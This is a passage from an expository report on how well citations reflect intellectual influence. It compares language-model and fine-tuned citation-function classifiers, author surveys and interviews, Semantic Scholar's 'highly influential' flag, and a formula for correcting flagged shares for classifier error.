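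The best prompts reached 0.62 on ACL-ARC and 0.76 on SciCite, while fine-tuned encoders reached 0.70 and 0.85 on the same citations. The 0.70 is an average over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point and scored between 0.64 and 0.76. Even the worst run beat the best prompt, but the spread is wider than many of the gaps between published systems on ACL-ARC, so rankings there based on single runs are unreliable.

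The errors matter more than the averages for anyone who wants to find influence. On SciCite, gpt-oss-20b labelled 30% of the "method" citations as background. On ACL-ARC, it labelled 43 of 80 comparisons as background and got 5 of 16 extensions right. Extension is the ACL-ARC class in which the new work most clearly contains part of the old. But those 16 results come from four citations, each classified under four versions of the prompt, and four citations are too few to show much about how well the model recognises extensions in general.

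### Stronger models, and models that disagree

The eight models in the November 2026 study are small, so their results don't show what the strongest systems can do. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) tested eleven models, including several commercial ones, on SciCite citations, without giving them examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.82, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.80, GPT-5-mini 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.73. Scores were lower with a second prompt. At least one commercial model therefore scored higher than the best prompt in Bezerra and Amancio's study, but still lower than their fine-tuned encoder. The two studies used different samples.

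Surprisingly, Sonnet scored lower than Haiku, although it is the more capable of the two Claude models. This may be because much of the difficulty lies in guessing where SciCite's annotators drew the line between categories such as background and method. Understanding scientific prose better gives a model no special advantage at that, whereas fine-tuning teaches it the annotators' habits directly. If so, stronger models may improve less on these datasets than their general progress would suggest.

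Published tests of citation-function classification have not kept up with new models. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but on a related task, in which the model compares a citation with a passage from its source and classifies the citation as correct or as containing one of nine kinds of error.

The human labels may also be part of the problem. Larsen and Jurowetzki prompted a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to label their 585 citations, and its labels matched the students' on 51%. (They also report a chance-corrected agreement of −0.80, which must be a mistake, because a 51% match across ten categories cannot give a negative value on the measure they used.) When they read 15 of the disagreements, they often found the model's reasoning more convincing than the student's label. Fifteen cases is a small sample, and a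 fluent explanation can persuade a reader of a wrong answer. But the students' labels are still a weak standard, because the students were working outside their field and chose "background" half the time.

Fogelson, Trišović and Thompson (2025) found in *LLMs in Citation Intent Classification* that different models often classify the same citation differently. They collected about 300 citations of AI *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that other researchers build on, and used three sentences around each to classify it as context, uses or extends. After trying many prompts and combinations, they got an F1 of 0.67 from GPT-4.1-mini and 0.50 from Llama 3.1. When they scored one system's labels against another's, the average F1 was 0.49 to 0.50. Poor reference labels alone would not explain this disagreement, because models that read the text correctly should agree with each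 other.

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since a system that is often wrong can't agree closely with one that is more often right. More worryingly, all the systems tended to report that authors had used or extended a model when they had only mentioned it. The smaller ones also credited the citing authors with uses that the sentence attributed to somebody else. A survey of AI research that relied on such labels would overestimate influence. But gpt-oss-20b erred the other way on SciCite, where it labeled "method" citations as background, so analysts can't assume that the bias always runs in the same direction.

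Small changes to the prompt also affect accuracy. In Karaca and Eravcı's tests on Turkish citations, rewriting the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 61% to 84%. Measuring a prompt's accuracy requires labelled citations, so researchers who use a model because no labels exist can't tell whether their prompt is a good one. Fogelson and colleagues note that companies update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to reproduce the labels later.

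### What a correct label shows

Even a perfect classifier would leave much about influence unknown. In the earlier refusal monitor example, the sentence "We monitor the middle layers, following earlier work" would get the label "uses" in ACL-ARC and "method" in SciCite, whether the finding guided the design or the authors added the citation afterwards.

A "uses" label is therefore good evidence of correspondence, and of access too if the team used a dataset or code, but it is weak evidence of difference. A team that trained on one standard collection of prompts might have got the same result with any of several others, or might have picked the collection because reviewers expect it. An "extension" label is stronger evidence of correspondence, which is why typed graphs of how methods descend from one another include extension as a separate kind of link.

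"Motivation" is the label that comes closest to saying that a cited work made a difference to the research, because it marks work that authors give as a reason for their own. But authors usually write the introduction last, and may cite the clearest published statement of a problem they had already decided to work on, so the reason they give may not be the actual one.

A "background" label is even less informative, because both formative influences and perfunctory citations can receive it. The physicist described earlier, whose project began with a paper that she later cited in a list of six, and a colleague who copied that list would both get "background" from any competent annotator. Treating background citations as perfunctory would be right for the colleague's citation but would overlook the paper's influence on her project.

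Classifiers also seem to do worse on the citations that matter most. On SciCite, which marks some citations as key to the citing paper, Bezerra and Amancio found 64% accuracy on key citations and 71% on the rest across the eight models. On ACL-ARC, they found 56% accuracy for citations in introductions and 27% for those in conclusions. They suspect the models rely on surface cues, such as "we use" or "in contrast to", which are scarcer where authors compress their argument. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar predicts directly which references were important with its "highly influential" flag, but this is a separate task with its own labels.

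### Removing background citations from a network

Function labels can still change what citation counts show. Bezerra, Silva and Amancio trained their classifier on SciCite and ran it on 149,375 citations from a large collection of papers, mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics. It labelled 57% as background, 40% as method and 3% as result. They then removed the background citations from a network where each paper is a point and each citation a link, and ranked the papers again. About half the papers and 62% of the links disappeared.

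They ranked papers by four measures of *centrality*, or importance in the network. The simplest is the number of incoming citations. PageRank also gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers. The paper that introduced Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, rose from 2nd to 1st by PageRank. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, an influential 2014 paper on labelling every pixel of an image, fell from 6th to 24th by PageRank and from 9th to 22nd by incoming citations. Rankings changed most for betweenness, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others. By that measure, one paper rose from 7th to 1st and another dropped out of the top ranks.

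The exact positions may not be reliable. The classifier found 85,535 background citations, but removing them reportedly deleted more than 105,000 links, and the published figures don't explain the difference. The classifier labelled 3% of citations as "result", compared with 14% in SciCite, perhaps because the fields differ or because it missed many result citations. Deleting three-fifths of the links at random would also change the ranking somewhat, so part of the movement may be unrelated to the citations' function.

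Bezerra and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of principle. They assume that purposeful citations indicate a paper's significance better than contextual ones do. The two best-known papers in the ranking show why this assumption is doubtful. Adam rises because researchers keep using it, but many use it because it is the usual choice, and several alternatives would have worked. The segmentation paper falls because later authors mostly mention it as background, even though many of them were working on networks that used its central idea, often through a more recent design that they cited as their method.

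## What citing authors report about influence

Readers can't tell from a background citation of the segmentation paper whether its idea went into the new network, but the people who designed the network may know. So several teams have asked citing authors which references influenced them. The answers are the most direct large-scale evidence of uptake, and researchers have also used them to train classifiers. But the answers depend on authors' memories and on how well they understand their own decisions.

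### A survey of 9,380 authors

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues selected papers published in 2000, 2005 and 2010, mostly in 15 fields and at every level of citation count. They then found papers from 2015 that cited them. In early 2018 they emailed each citing paper's corresponding author to ask about two references. In all, 9,380 authors answered questions about 17,154 references.

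The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Authors chose one of five answers, each with a short explanation. The table leaves out self-citations.

| Answer | Explanation given to authors | Share of references |
|---|---|---|
| Very minor or minor | The paper would have been very similar without it, or it affected a small part, such as sentences in the discussion | 54% |
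| Moderate | It affected an important part, such as an additional analysis | About 29% |
| Major or very major | It affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, or motivated the whole project | 17.6% |

The question is close to the definition of uptake, but it covers a whole paper rather than one finding. Some "moderate" answers also describe uptake, because adding an analysis is a changed choice. By the authors' reports, between 18% and 46% of these references involved uptake. Some of the other 54% were probably baselines or sources of facts that the paper needed, so not all of them were perfunctory.

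The true share may be higher than 54%, because authors skipped any reference they didn't remember, and forgotten references probably had little influence. But it may also be lower, because obscure papers make up more of this sample than of citations in general, and authors rated them as less influential on average.

Only about 15% of the 63,049 people invited to take the survey finished it. Men were somewhat more likely to reply, and authors in high-impact journals slightly less likely. Respondents were also recalling work they had published about three years earlier and planned even before that.

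The survey's 15 fields did not include computer science. The nearest were electrical engineering, telecommunications and linguistics. Answers were broadly similar across fields, with "minor" the most common answer in all but physical chemistry and applied physics, where "moderate" was most common. Computer science may well be similar, but the survey can't confirm it. A separate survey of language-technology researchers comes closer to AI.

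### Do authors cite famous papers for show?

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that references to highly cited papers were more likely to have influenced the research that cited them. In their model, the chance that a reference had major or very major influence was 6.2% if the paper already had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. Because each author rated two references, they could allow for some people rating more generously than others. The finding is the reverse of Cozzens's prediction that, if authors cite mainly to persuade, the references that matter least to their research should go disproportionately to famous papers.

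The exact percentages depend on the values chosen for the model's other variables, which is probably why even the figure for papers with 1,000 citations is below the overall 17.6%. The upward trend is more informative, and it counts against the view that researchers cite famous papers mainly for show. Still, roughly four in five citations to papers with 10,000 citations did not reflect major influence. A famous paper can therefore have thousands of perfunctory citations and a larger share of influential ones than an obscure paper.

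The trend is also too weak to help much in judging a single citation. *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, reports a correlation of only 0.046 between influence ratings and the logarithm of the citation count. Papers with ten times as many citations were rated about 0.13 points higher on average on the five-point scale. In many fields, new citations were about equally influential whether the cited paper already had a handful of citations or a hundred.

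Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that one paper with 1,000 citations is probably much more influential than 100 papers with 10 each. Their model implies that each citation to a paper with 10 citations has about an 8.5% chance of reflecting major influence. The 100 papers would therefore have had major influence about 85 times in total, and the single paper about 156 times, which is less than double.

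Timing may be part of the explanation. Authors had discovered 58% of their references before the project began or in its early stages, such as design and data collection. They found the rest during analysis, writing or peer review, too late to affect the original design. References they found while drafting the manuscript scored about one point lower for influence than those they knew before the project. Researchers tended to discover highly cited papers earlier, and more often through colleagues and talks, and they knew the contents of these papers slightly better.

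The team also tested whether a citation count changes how researchers see a paper. At the start of the survey, a random 15% of respondents saw each reference's citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year. All respondents then rated the paper's quality as a percentile within its field. For papers in the less cited half, seeing the count lowered the average rating of overall quality by 2.9 points. Ratings of novelty, significance and generalisability fell by 3.6 to 4.9 points. Ratings of validity fell by 2.1 points, which could be chance. For papers in the more cited half, seeing the count made little difference.

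Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that a low citation count makes a paper look worse, so researchers read it less carefully and it influences them less. The experiment tested only the first step, since respondents had already read and cited the papers. In the 2020 version, the team put most weight on status and warned against explaining the pattern just by the higher quality of famous papers. By 2022 they were more cautious and suspected that differences in quality were still the key factor, because the experimental effects were modest. Either explanation is compatible with uptake, since a researcher who reads a paper closely because it is famous, and then changes her method, has still taken up its finding.

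### Choosing between two papers

Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016), in *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, used a simpler task. They invited 19,546 researchers at three American universities, and 9.4% took part. Respondents saw up to ten pairs of papers, with titles, authors, journals and years but no citation counts. For each pair they answered "Which paper do you believe is more influential for your own research?"

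When both papers in a pair came from the ten most cited works in the respondent's own reference lists, respondents chose the more cited one 51% of the time, in 5,930 comparisons. The preference was no stronger when the papers were thousands of citations apart. Respondents were not clicking at random, since in a check at one university they preferred a top-cited work from their own references to a randomly chosen paper 98% of the time.

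This result is compatible with the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because Radicchi and colleagues compared famous papers with even more famous ones and asked about a person's research as a whole. In both studies, citation counts were a very poor guide to which works had influenced a particular researcher.

When respondents compared one of their own papers with a top-cited work, they chose their own 61% of the time, although it was the more cited of the two in only 0.5% of cases. Radicchi and colleagues treat this as a bias but acknowledge that researchers base much of their work on their own earlier results. When both papers were the respondent's own, respondents chose the more cited one 61% of the time, and almost 75% of the time when the citation counts differed by at least 50.

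Radicchi and colleagues conclude from this last result that citation counts match expert opinion when researchers compare papers without bias. That seems too strong, because authors often know which of their papers other people cite and may choose those, a possibility the team also raises. And most of a paper's citations come from other researchers, so its influence on its own author is a poor test of whether those citations reflect influence.

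### What an interview can add

Ratings and forced choices allow only one answer per citation. *An interview-based study of the functions of citations in academic writing* (Harwood, 2009) let authors explain their citations at length. Harwood interviewed six computer scientists and six sociologists at a British university. Before each interview, he read a recent publication by the interviewee and highlighted every citation. The interviewee then reread the text and said what each citation was for, naming any number of purposes without a set list of categories.

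Harwood sorted the answers into eleven functions. On average, 55.1% of a computer scientist's citations and 52.8% of a sociologist's served more than one function. The computer scientists most often mentioned "signposting", or directing readers to further reading, 117 times across 264 citations. They mentioned "building", where the author develops earlier methods or ideas, only 30 times. The sociologists used citations to argue with their sources 146 times, and the computer scientists only four times. With six people in each field, the exact proportions are weak evidence about either discipline.

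The individual explanations are more useful. One computer scientist cited three works for a single method of calculation, and a reader of the text could take all three as sources of the method. In the interview, he said that one of the cited authors had invented it in 1958 but had described it too mathematically for most readers, so he also cited two works that explained it better. A function classifier could easily label all three "uses", and a rating scale might separate them but wouldn't show why they differed.

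Another computer scientist added a 60-second penalty when users in his experiment submitted no answer, as an earlier paper had suggested for a similar task. He told Harwood that he had "adopted somebody else's methods", and Harwood classed the citation as support for a choice that reviewers might question. If he added the penalty because of the earlier paper, the citation reflects real influence and also helps to persuade reviewers.

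Interviews have their own weaknesses. Harwood sometimes suggested an interpretation and the author agreed, which is weaker evidence than an explanation the author offered unprompted. Some authors explained citations in groups, and two said they had been citing "automatically". He also asked what each citation did in the text, which can differ from what the cited work contributed to the research.

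### Influences that authors did not cite

Asking authors only about their reference lists misses works that influenced them but that they didn't cite. Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, asked corresponding authors published in 57 journals which earlier works had most directly inspired their paper's central hypothesis or method. Each author was offered up to eight references from the paper but could also name other works. They received replies for 2,295 of 12,681 papers.

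For 313 papers with complete reference lists, authors named 839 works as influences, and 89 (10.6%) were missing from the lists. The true share may be higher, because the suggested references probably made authors more likely to name works they had cited. The figure also excludes conversations and other influences that were not scholarly works.

The replies also show that little of this influence is visible in the citing papers' text. Pandey and colleagues had usable citing passages for 1,640 of the works that authors named. A classifier found a passage that described building on the work's ideas, framing or methods for only 7.6% of them, compared with 1.8% of other works cited in the same papers. Two people read the passages for 40 of the named works that the classifier had not labelled and found none that described building on the work, so the low figure doesn't seem to result from missed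 passages.

Authors may often leave out works that shaped their research, or credit works that made less difference than they believe. The passages can't show which is more common. Also, only 4% of the 1,633 cases the team used for evaluation came from computer science and mathematics, so the sample includes little AI research.

### Can authors know what influenced them?

Citing authors may be wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, people name a cause that seems plausible. They are right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and often wrong when it was neither.

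One of their examples is a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of them swinging. People typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum until they could catch it. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

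A researcher could make the same mistake by crediting a well-known methods paper for an idea that came from a remark in a seminar. This is a particular problem for the finding that famous papers have more influence. Authors might rate a famous paper highly because it is a plausible cause, even if it affected them no more than an obscure one.

Nisbett and Wilson also had students read a passage from a novel, with or without certain descriptions. The descriptions made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but most of the students who read them thought they did. Students who read the version without them predicted almost the same effects. Both groups seem to have relied on the same general beliefs about what moves readers. A similar test for citations would ask colleagues who took no part in a project to guess its authors' ratings of influence. If they guessed well, the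 authors' answers might reflect little more than what any expert would find plausible.

Nisbett and Wilson set out some of the argument's limits. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and said their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. Most of the experiments concerned small influences on quick judgments, whereas researchers may spend weeks choosing a method, and often discuss the decision and write down their reasons. In the earlier invented example, the team that moved its monitor to the middle layers after reading a finding would probably remember why. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when a cause is noticeable and plausible, as the finding was. Authors' reports are therefore more credible for large, deliberate changes than for small or gradual ones.

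Teplitskiy and colleagues used their experiment to answer this criticism. They reasoned that if authors adjusted their answers to look respectable or consistent, learning that a paper was highly cited should raise their rating of its influence. The citation counts appeared before the question about influence, but seeing them had no measurable effect on the answers. In the 2020 version, the correlation between seeing the counts and the influence rating was 0.009.

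This is some evidence that authors weren't simply giving famous papers higher ratings to make a good impression. But respondents had already cited the papers, and many probably knew which ones were famous without seeing the counts. The counts changed quality ratings by only a few points, so an even smaller effect on influence ratings would be hard to detect. The overall correlation would also miss an effect that raised the ratings of famous papers and lowered those of obscure ones. The experiment also tested only one kind of bias. An author who has forgotten a source or is mistaken about where an idea came from would give the same wrong answer with or without the count.

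### Friends, rivals and coauthors

Personal relationships may affect the answers too. In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed the same survey and found that respondents who knew the cited author personally had 1.8 times the odds of giving a higher influence rating. This may reflect real influence, since conversations can convey details that a paper leaves out. It may also mean that respondents rate the work of people they know more generously.

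If people favour friends, they may also give rivals too little credit. The survey had no questions about rivalry, so it can't show how common this is. One sociologist Harwood interviewed did credit a researcher "in the interests of fairness" because he had largely created the field, even though she thought she had improved on his method. Other interviewees admitted citing their own or a colleague's work to advertise it. So some authors will admit in private to motives they wouldn't put in a paper, but those who agree to an interview may be more candid than most.

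Most papers have several authors, and the one who answers the survey may not have chosen the reference. When a coauthor had added it, respondents rated its influence 0.27 points lower and their own knowledge of it 0.54 points lower. Some of these references probably did matter less, but the respondent may also not have known how much a reference mattered to the colleague who ran the experiment. In the free-text answers Duede and colleagues read about how people had found their references, one respondent "would assume" that a coauthor had used a database search, and several others said they did not remember.

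A human author faces the same difficulty when an AI system did part of the research or writing. Suppose an AI agent searches the literature, picks a method from a paper it finds and drafts the article. The human author could truthfully say the paper did not influence her, even though the method came from it. She could also see another paper cited in the draft, find the citation plausible and report an influence that never occurred. The 2018 survey came too early to measure how often either happens.

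Records kept during the research would rely less on memory. Harwood describes work by White and Wang, who followed agricultural economists for three years and tracked which sources they selected, read and cited. He thought this approach addressed the problem of recall well but was difficult to carry out. Logs from AI agents could be much easier to collect, since software can record every document an agent opens and when. Like other dated records, they would mainly be evidence of access. Researchers would still need to check the reasons an agent gives for its choices, as they do with a person's. But they may also be able to rerun the task without the paper and see whether the agent chooses the same method.

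## Predicting influence from the text and checking the predictions

Surveys reach only a small share of the hundreds of millions of citations that search engines index, so several teams have collected labels for a small sample and trained a program to predict the rest. Such a program works much like a function classifier, but it estimates how much a reference mattered instead of what the reference does in the text. How far to trust the predictions depends on who labelled the sample and how often the program is wrong.

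### Forty researchers and a hundred papers

Zhu and colleagues ran the founding validation study. They used a blog post to invite researchers to list, in an online form, a few of their own papers and the essential references in each, "those without which the work would not have been possible". Forty people replied, 30 of them computer scientists. They supplied 100 papers with 3,143 references and marked 322 of the references (10.3%) as essential. A 2007 project had collected author ratings for just 22 papers.

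The form also told the volunteers that most papers are based on one to four essential references, and they named 3.2 per paper on average. The 10.3% therefore partly reflects the instructions. Authors in the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues were not told this, and they rated 17.6% of references as having major or very major influence. The volunteers also chose which papers to submit, and may have picked ones whose sources they remembered well.

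Zhu and colleagues then computed about 40 features of each reference, of five kinds:

- how often the paper mentions it, and in how many sections
- how similar its title, or the sentences citing it, are to parts of the paper
- which words appear near the citation, such as "inspired"
- where in the sentence and the paper the citations appear
- other facts, such as its age, its total citation count and whether the two papers share an author

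They divided most features by the highest value in the same paper, which makes long and short papers comparable. If a paper mentions one reference ten times and the others once each, the first scores 1 and the others 0.1.

They trained a classifier on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth. In each paper, the classifier marked the three references it scored highest as essential. The table gives its F-measure (F1) on essential references, averaged over papers.

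| Information used | F-measure |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.10 |
| Total citation count of the reference | 0.12 |
| Number of mentions in the paper | 0.35 |
| Mentions and similarity of the title to the paper's main sections | 0.39 |
| The above and the number of sections mentioning it | 0.41 |
| The above and whether the papers share an author | 0.42 |

A work's fame was almost useless for predicting whether it was essential to a particular paper. The best single predictor was the number of times the paper mentioned it, probably because authors seldom return to a reference they added only to meet readers' expectations. But baselines also get many mentions, and a paper may mention an essential tool only once.

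The best model had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.48, so on average little more than one of its three choices per paper was right. Using every feature instead of only four lowered the F-measure from 0.42 to 0.37. The 0.42 may be slightly optimistic, because the team seems to have chosen the four features using the same 100 papers the model was tested on.

Nobody knows how close 0.42 is to the best possible score, because only one author labelled each paper, and only once. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking coauthors to label the same paper, asking the same author again after a long delay, and comparing the program with outside experts. If coauthors often disagreed about which references were essential, no program could score very high.

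### The "highly influential" flag

The best-known prediction of this kind is Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" flag. According to the search engine's help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, the flag marks citations where the cited work had a "significant impact on the citing publication". A machine-learning model assigns the flag using factors that include the number of citations and the text around each one. For details, the page cites *Identifying Meaningful Citations* by Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015).

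Valenzuela and colleagues used labels from an outside expert instead of the citing authors. The expert read 465 pairs of citing and cited papers in computational linguistics and sorted them into four classes: related work, comparison, using the work and extending it. The team counted the last two classes, 14.6% of the pairs, as important. On a subset, a second expert agreed about importance 93.9% of the time. If both experts called 14.6% of that subset important, kappa is about 0.76.

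The classifier used twelve groups of features, including the number of mentions in each section, phrases such as "we follow", shared authors, appearances in tables or captions, and mentions without a formal citation, such as "Stanford parser". Mentions per section were again the most useful. At a recall of 0.90, they gave a precision of 0.37 on their own, compared with about 0.65 for the full system. These figures imply that the full system flagged about 20% of all the pairs and 8% of the unimportant ones. The team chose this high-recall setting for its search engine to miss few important citations.

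The dataset has only 69 important pairs, too few to establish the recall firmly. Raising recall from 0.80 to 0.90 means finding about seven more. Pride and Knoth tested similar features on the same pairs in *Incidental or influential?* (2017). Their classifier found many of the influential pairs, but its performance dropped substantially at a recall of 0.90 because it had trouble with the last few.

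The flag did worse when *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) later tested it on 1,783 passages from papers in psychology, medicine and computer science. Outside annotators had labelled 33% of the passages "impact-revealing", meaning that the text emphasised the cited work's significance. Against these labels, the flag had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.53, which implies that it also marked 19% of the passages without that label. Some of the drop may come from the new definition, since authors can use a tool without saying that it was significant.

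*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a test against authors' labels of which references were essential, using 1,037 papers from Zhu and colleagues' data. A new metric called CausalCite reached 80% accuracy, about 5 points more than the flag and 9 more than plain citation counts. The flag therefore beat citation counts by only about 4 points.

Such errors matter little to a reader who just wants somewhere to start, which is how Semantic Scholar's product page, *Our Product*, recommends using the flag when a paper has too many citations to read. They matter more when influential citations are counted to measure a paper's impact, as in *APRES* (2026), an AI system that evaluates and revises papers. Its 26,707 machine-learning papers had an average count of 2.07, so one or two wrong flags could change a typical paper's count considerably.

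### What authors know and outsiders can see

Valenzuela and colleagues called their experts "unbiased", in contrast to the authors in the study by Zhu and colleagues. This is reasonable, because outsiders have no friends to credit or rivals to slight. But they can judge only what the text shows. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that third parties may overestimate how many citations are rhetorical, because they tend to assume a citation is rhetorical unless the text clearly engages with the cited work.

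The experts and the citing authors who supplied the labels also answered different questions. Suppose a team runs a standard program that identifies parts of speech, and takes its research question from a paper that it mentions once under related work. An expert following Valenzuela and colleagues' scheme would mark the program as important and the paper as incidental. The team might well say the opposite if asked what its work could not have done without. Both answers could be correct, but only the paper that supplied the question is clearly a case of uptake.

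Pride and Knoth (2020), in *An Authoritative Approach to Citation Classification*, collected author labels on a much larger scale. They emailed the first author on each of 26,652 papers from many disciplines, and 883 of these authors labelled 11,233 citations. Each author saw the full paper in an online tool and chose one of the six ACL-ARC functions for each citation, which took about nine minutes per paper. In interviews, six people who had tested the tool said they seldom needed the citing sentence, because the cited work's title and author's name were usually enough to remind them why they had cited it.

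The authors labelled 9.9% of citations as motivation and 6.2% as extension, while the outside experts who labelled ACL-ARC used those labels for about 5% and 4%. Pride and Knoth conclude that authors were about twice as likely to choose these labels and that only authors can provide this level of insight. This is plausible, since a paper's text often doesn't reveal what motivated it. But the two groups labelled different papers, and ACL-ARC covers only computational linguistics, so some of the gap may reflect differences between fields. Also, only 3.3% of authors replied, and they may not be typical.

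Pride and Knoth also report a correlation of 0.93 between the two datasets and take it as evidence that authors and experts largely agree. But the correlation compares only the share of citations in each of the six categories, so two groups could both label half of all citations as background and still disagree about which ones.

A direct comparison needs both authors' reports and outside readers' labels for the same citations, and the study by Pandey and colleagues comes close to this. Their text classifier, based on 1,202 passages labelled by outside readers, found signs of influence for only 7.6% of the works that authors had named as influences and for which citing text was available. A classifier based on such labels can therefore miss most of the influences that authors report.

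### Language models that read more of the paper

Bezerra and Amancio found that prompted open-weight models did worse than fine-tuned classifiers at identifying citation function. Language models may be better suited to judging influence, because that can require comparing passages from across a paper. *PST-Bench* (2024) gives a program a paper's full text and requires it to find the references that directly inspired the paper's main idea or supplied its basic method. One criterion is whether the paper would have been impossible without the reference. This is stricter than uptake, which requires only that some choice would have been different.

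Collison and colleagues gave a model the citing paper's title and abstract, along with the passages about all its references, and had it rank the references together as high, medium or low impact. Because a model's output can depend on the order of a list, they shuffled the references, repeated the task three times and took the majority label. The table compares this approach with the flag and with an earlier method that judges each citation separately. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

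| Method | Precision | Recall | Other citations wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar flag | 0.58 | 0.53 | 19% |
| GPT-5.1, one citation at a time | 0.50 | 0.64 | 32% |
| GPT-5.1, all references together | 0.72 | 0.64 | 12% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from comparing references with one another. When a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, judged each citation separately using the same definitions of impact, it found 92% of the influential ones but also marked about half of the others as influential. Ranking the citations together cut this false-positive rate to about 11% but lowered recall to 53%. The F1 score barely changed, so the better method depends on whether it is worse to miss influential citations or to mark others as influential.

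The models also left references out of long lists. For papers with 200 to 240 references, GPT-5.1 omitted about 70 on average and o4-mini more than 170. Newer models may omit fewer.

These scores still measure agreement with outside annotators. In a pilot, Collison and colleagues asked six PhD students from their own laboratory to rank the references in papers the students had co-authored. GPT-5.1's rankings correlated above 0.7 with each student's. This is promising, but six colleagues are not a representative sample, and a high correlation over a whole list doesn't guarantee agreement about the top few. In interviews, the students said that authors sometimes cite a work in a way that doesn't match how much it influenced them.

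As a further check, the team counted high-impact citations to papers published in 1996 and 2000 at a leading computational linguistics conference and elsewhere. Three of these papers had won an award for lasting influence, and each ranked in the top four for its year by this count. However, award committees may also look at citation counts, and results for three winners can't show whether the labels on individual citations are right.

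*From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026) uses the structure of the full citing paper to assign credit to the works it cites. The method gives the citing paper a total importance of 1, which a language model divides among the sections, then the paragraphs, then the passages about cited work. Suppose the introduction gets 0.20, one of its paragraphs gets a quarter of that, and a passage citing two works gets 40% of the paragraph's share. The passage is worth 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.02, and each work gets 0.01. A work's total credit is the sum of its scores across the paper.

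They compared the results with human annotations of 50 papers and with the judgments of two larger models. Small local models did reasonably well, but simple measures such as the number of mentions were not enough. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that the number of mentions was the best single signal but far from accurate.

The method measures how important a passage is to the finished paper, which may differ from how much the cited work influenced the research. A paper that supplied the whole research question might be mentioned in only one sentence and so get almost no credit. Ebrahimi and colleagues started with a measure that is better in principle, the Shapley value from game theory. It gives each contributor its average effect over every possible combination of contributors. They dropped it because calculating it would require versions of the paper written without various sets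 of references, and no such versions exist.

### Correcting a share for the program's errors

Even an inaccurate program can estimate how common influential citations are, provided that its error rates are known. Let *p* be the true share of influential citations and *q* the share the program flags. The program flags a fraction *s* of the influential citations, which is its recall, and a fraction *f* of the others, which is its false-positive rate. Then

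q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the program flags 15% of a field's citations, with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The true share is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10. In another field with the same true share and recall but a false-positive rate of 0.05, the program would flag only 10.5% of citations.

| Per 1,000 citations | First field | Other field |
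|---|---|---|
| Influential | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 150 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 57% |

Anyone comparing the flags would conclude that influential citations were over 40% more common in the first field, although they are equally common. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the 90 wrong flags, so 60% of the flags in the first field would still be wrong.

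Such differences in error rates are likely. Collison and colleagues looked at passages that three models had all wrongly marked as high-impact. These passages typically described the cited work in detail and had a median length of 954 characters, compared with 238 for passages the models had correctly rejected. A program like this would probably give more false flags in a field where authors usually explain earlier methods at length. The flagged share also depends on access, because Semantic Scholar can flag a citation only if it has the citing paper's full text. If it had the text for only 60% of papers in the first field, and the missing papers were otherwise similar, the flagged share would fall from 15% to 9%. A comparison between interpretability papers and other AI research would therefore need separate error rates for each.

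The correction also depends on estimating those rates precisely. If researchers measured the false-positive rate of 0.10 on 400 uninfluential citations, it would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. At 0.13, the formula gives a true share of 4%, and at 0.07 it gives 15%. Uncertainty in the recall, which this calculation leaves out, would widen the range.

Error rates measured on one sample can also be entirely wrong for another. In an article published by EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, Semantic Scholar reported about 40 million highly influential citations among more than 400 million, or nearly 10%. With the error rates implied by Valenzuela and colleagues' test, the true share would be about 2%. With those from Collison and colleagues' test, the formula gives a negative share. That test's false-positive rate of 19% can't hold for a collection in which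 the program flags only 10% of citations, so at least one of these figures must not apply to the whole collection.

### What a sound validation needs

The labels should come from the citing authors, because outsiders can't see influences that the text doesn't show. The authors should also work in the field under study, since a program tested on computational linguistics papers may make different errors on AI safety papers.

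The sample should be random and include citations the program didn't flag. Checking only flagged citations would measure the program's precision but not its recall, because it would leave out the citations the program should have flagged but didn't. Low response rates can undo much of the benefit of random selection, so researchers should also compare the papers of those who replied with the papers of those who didn't.

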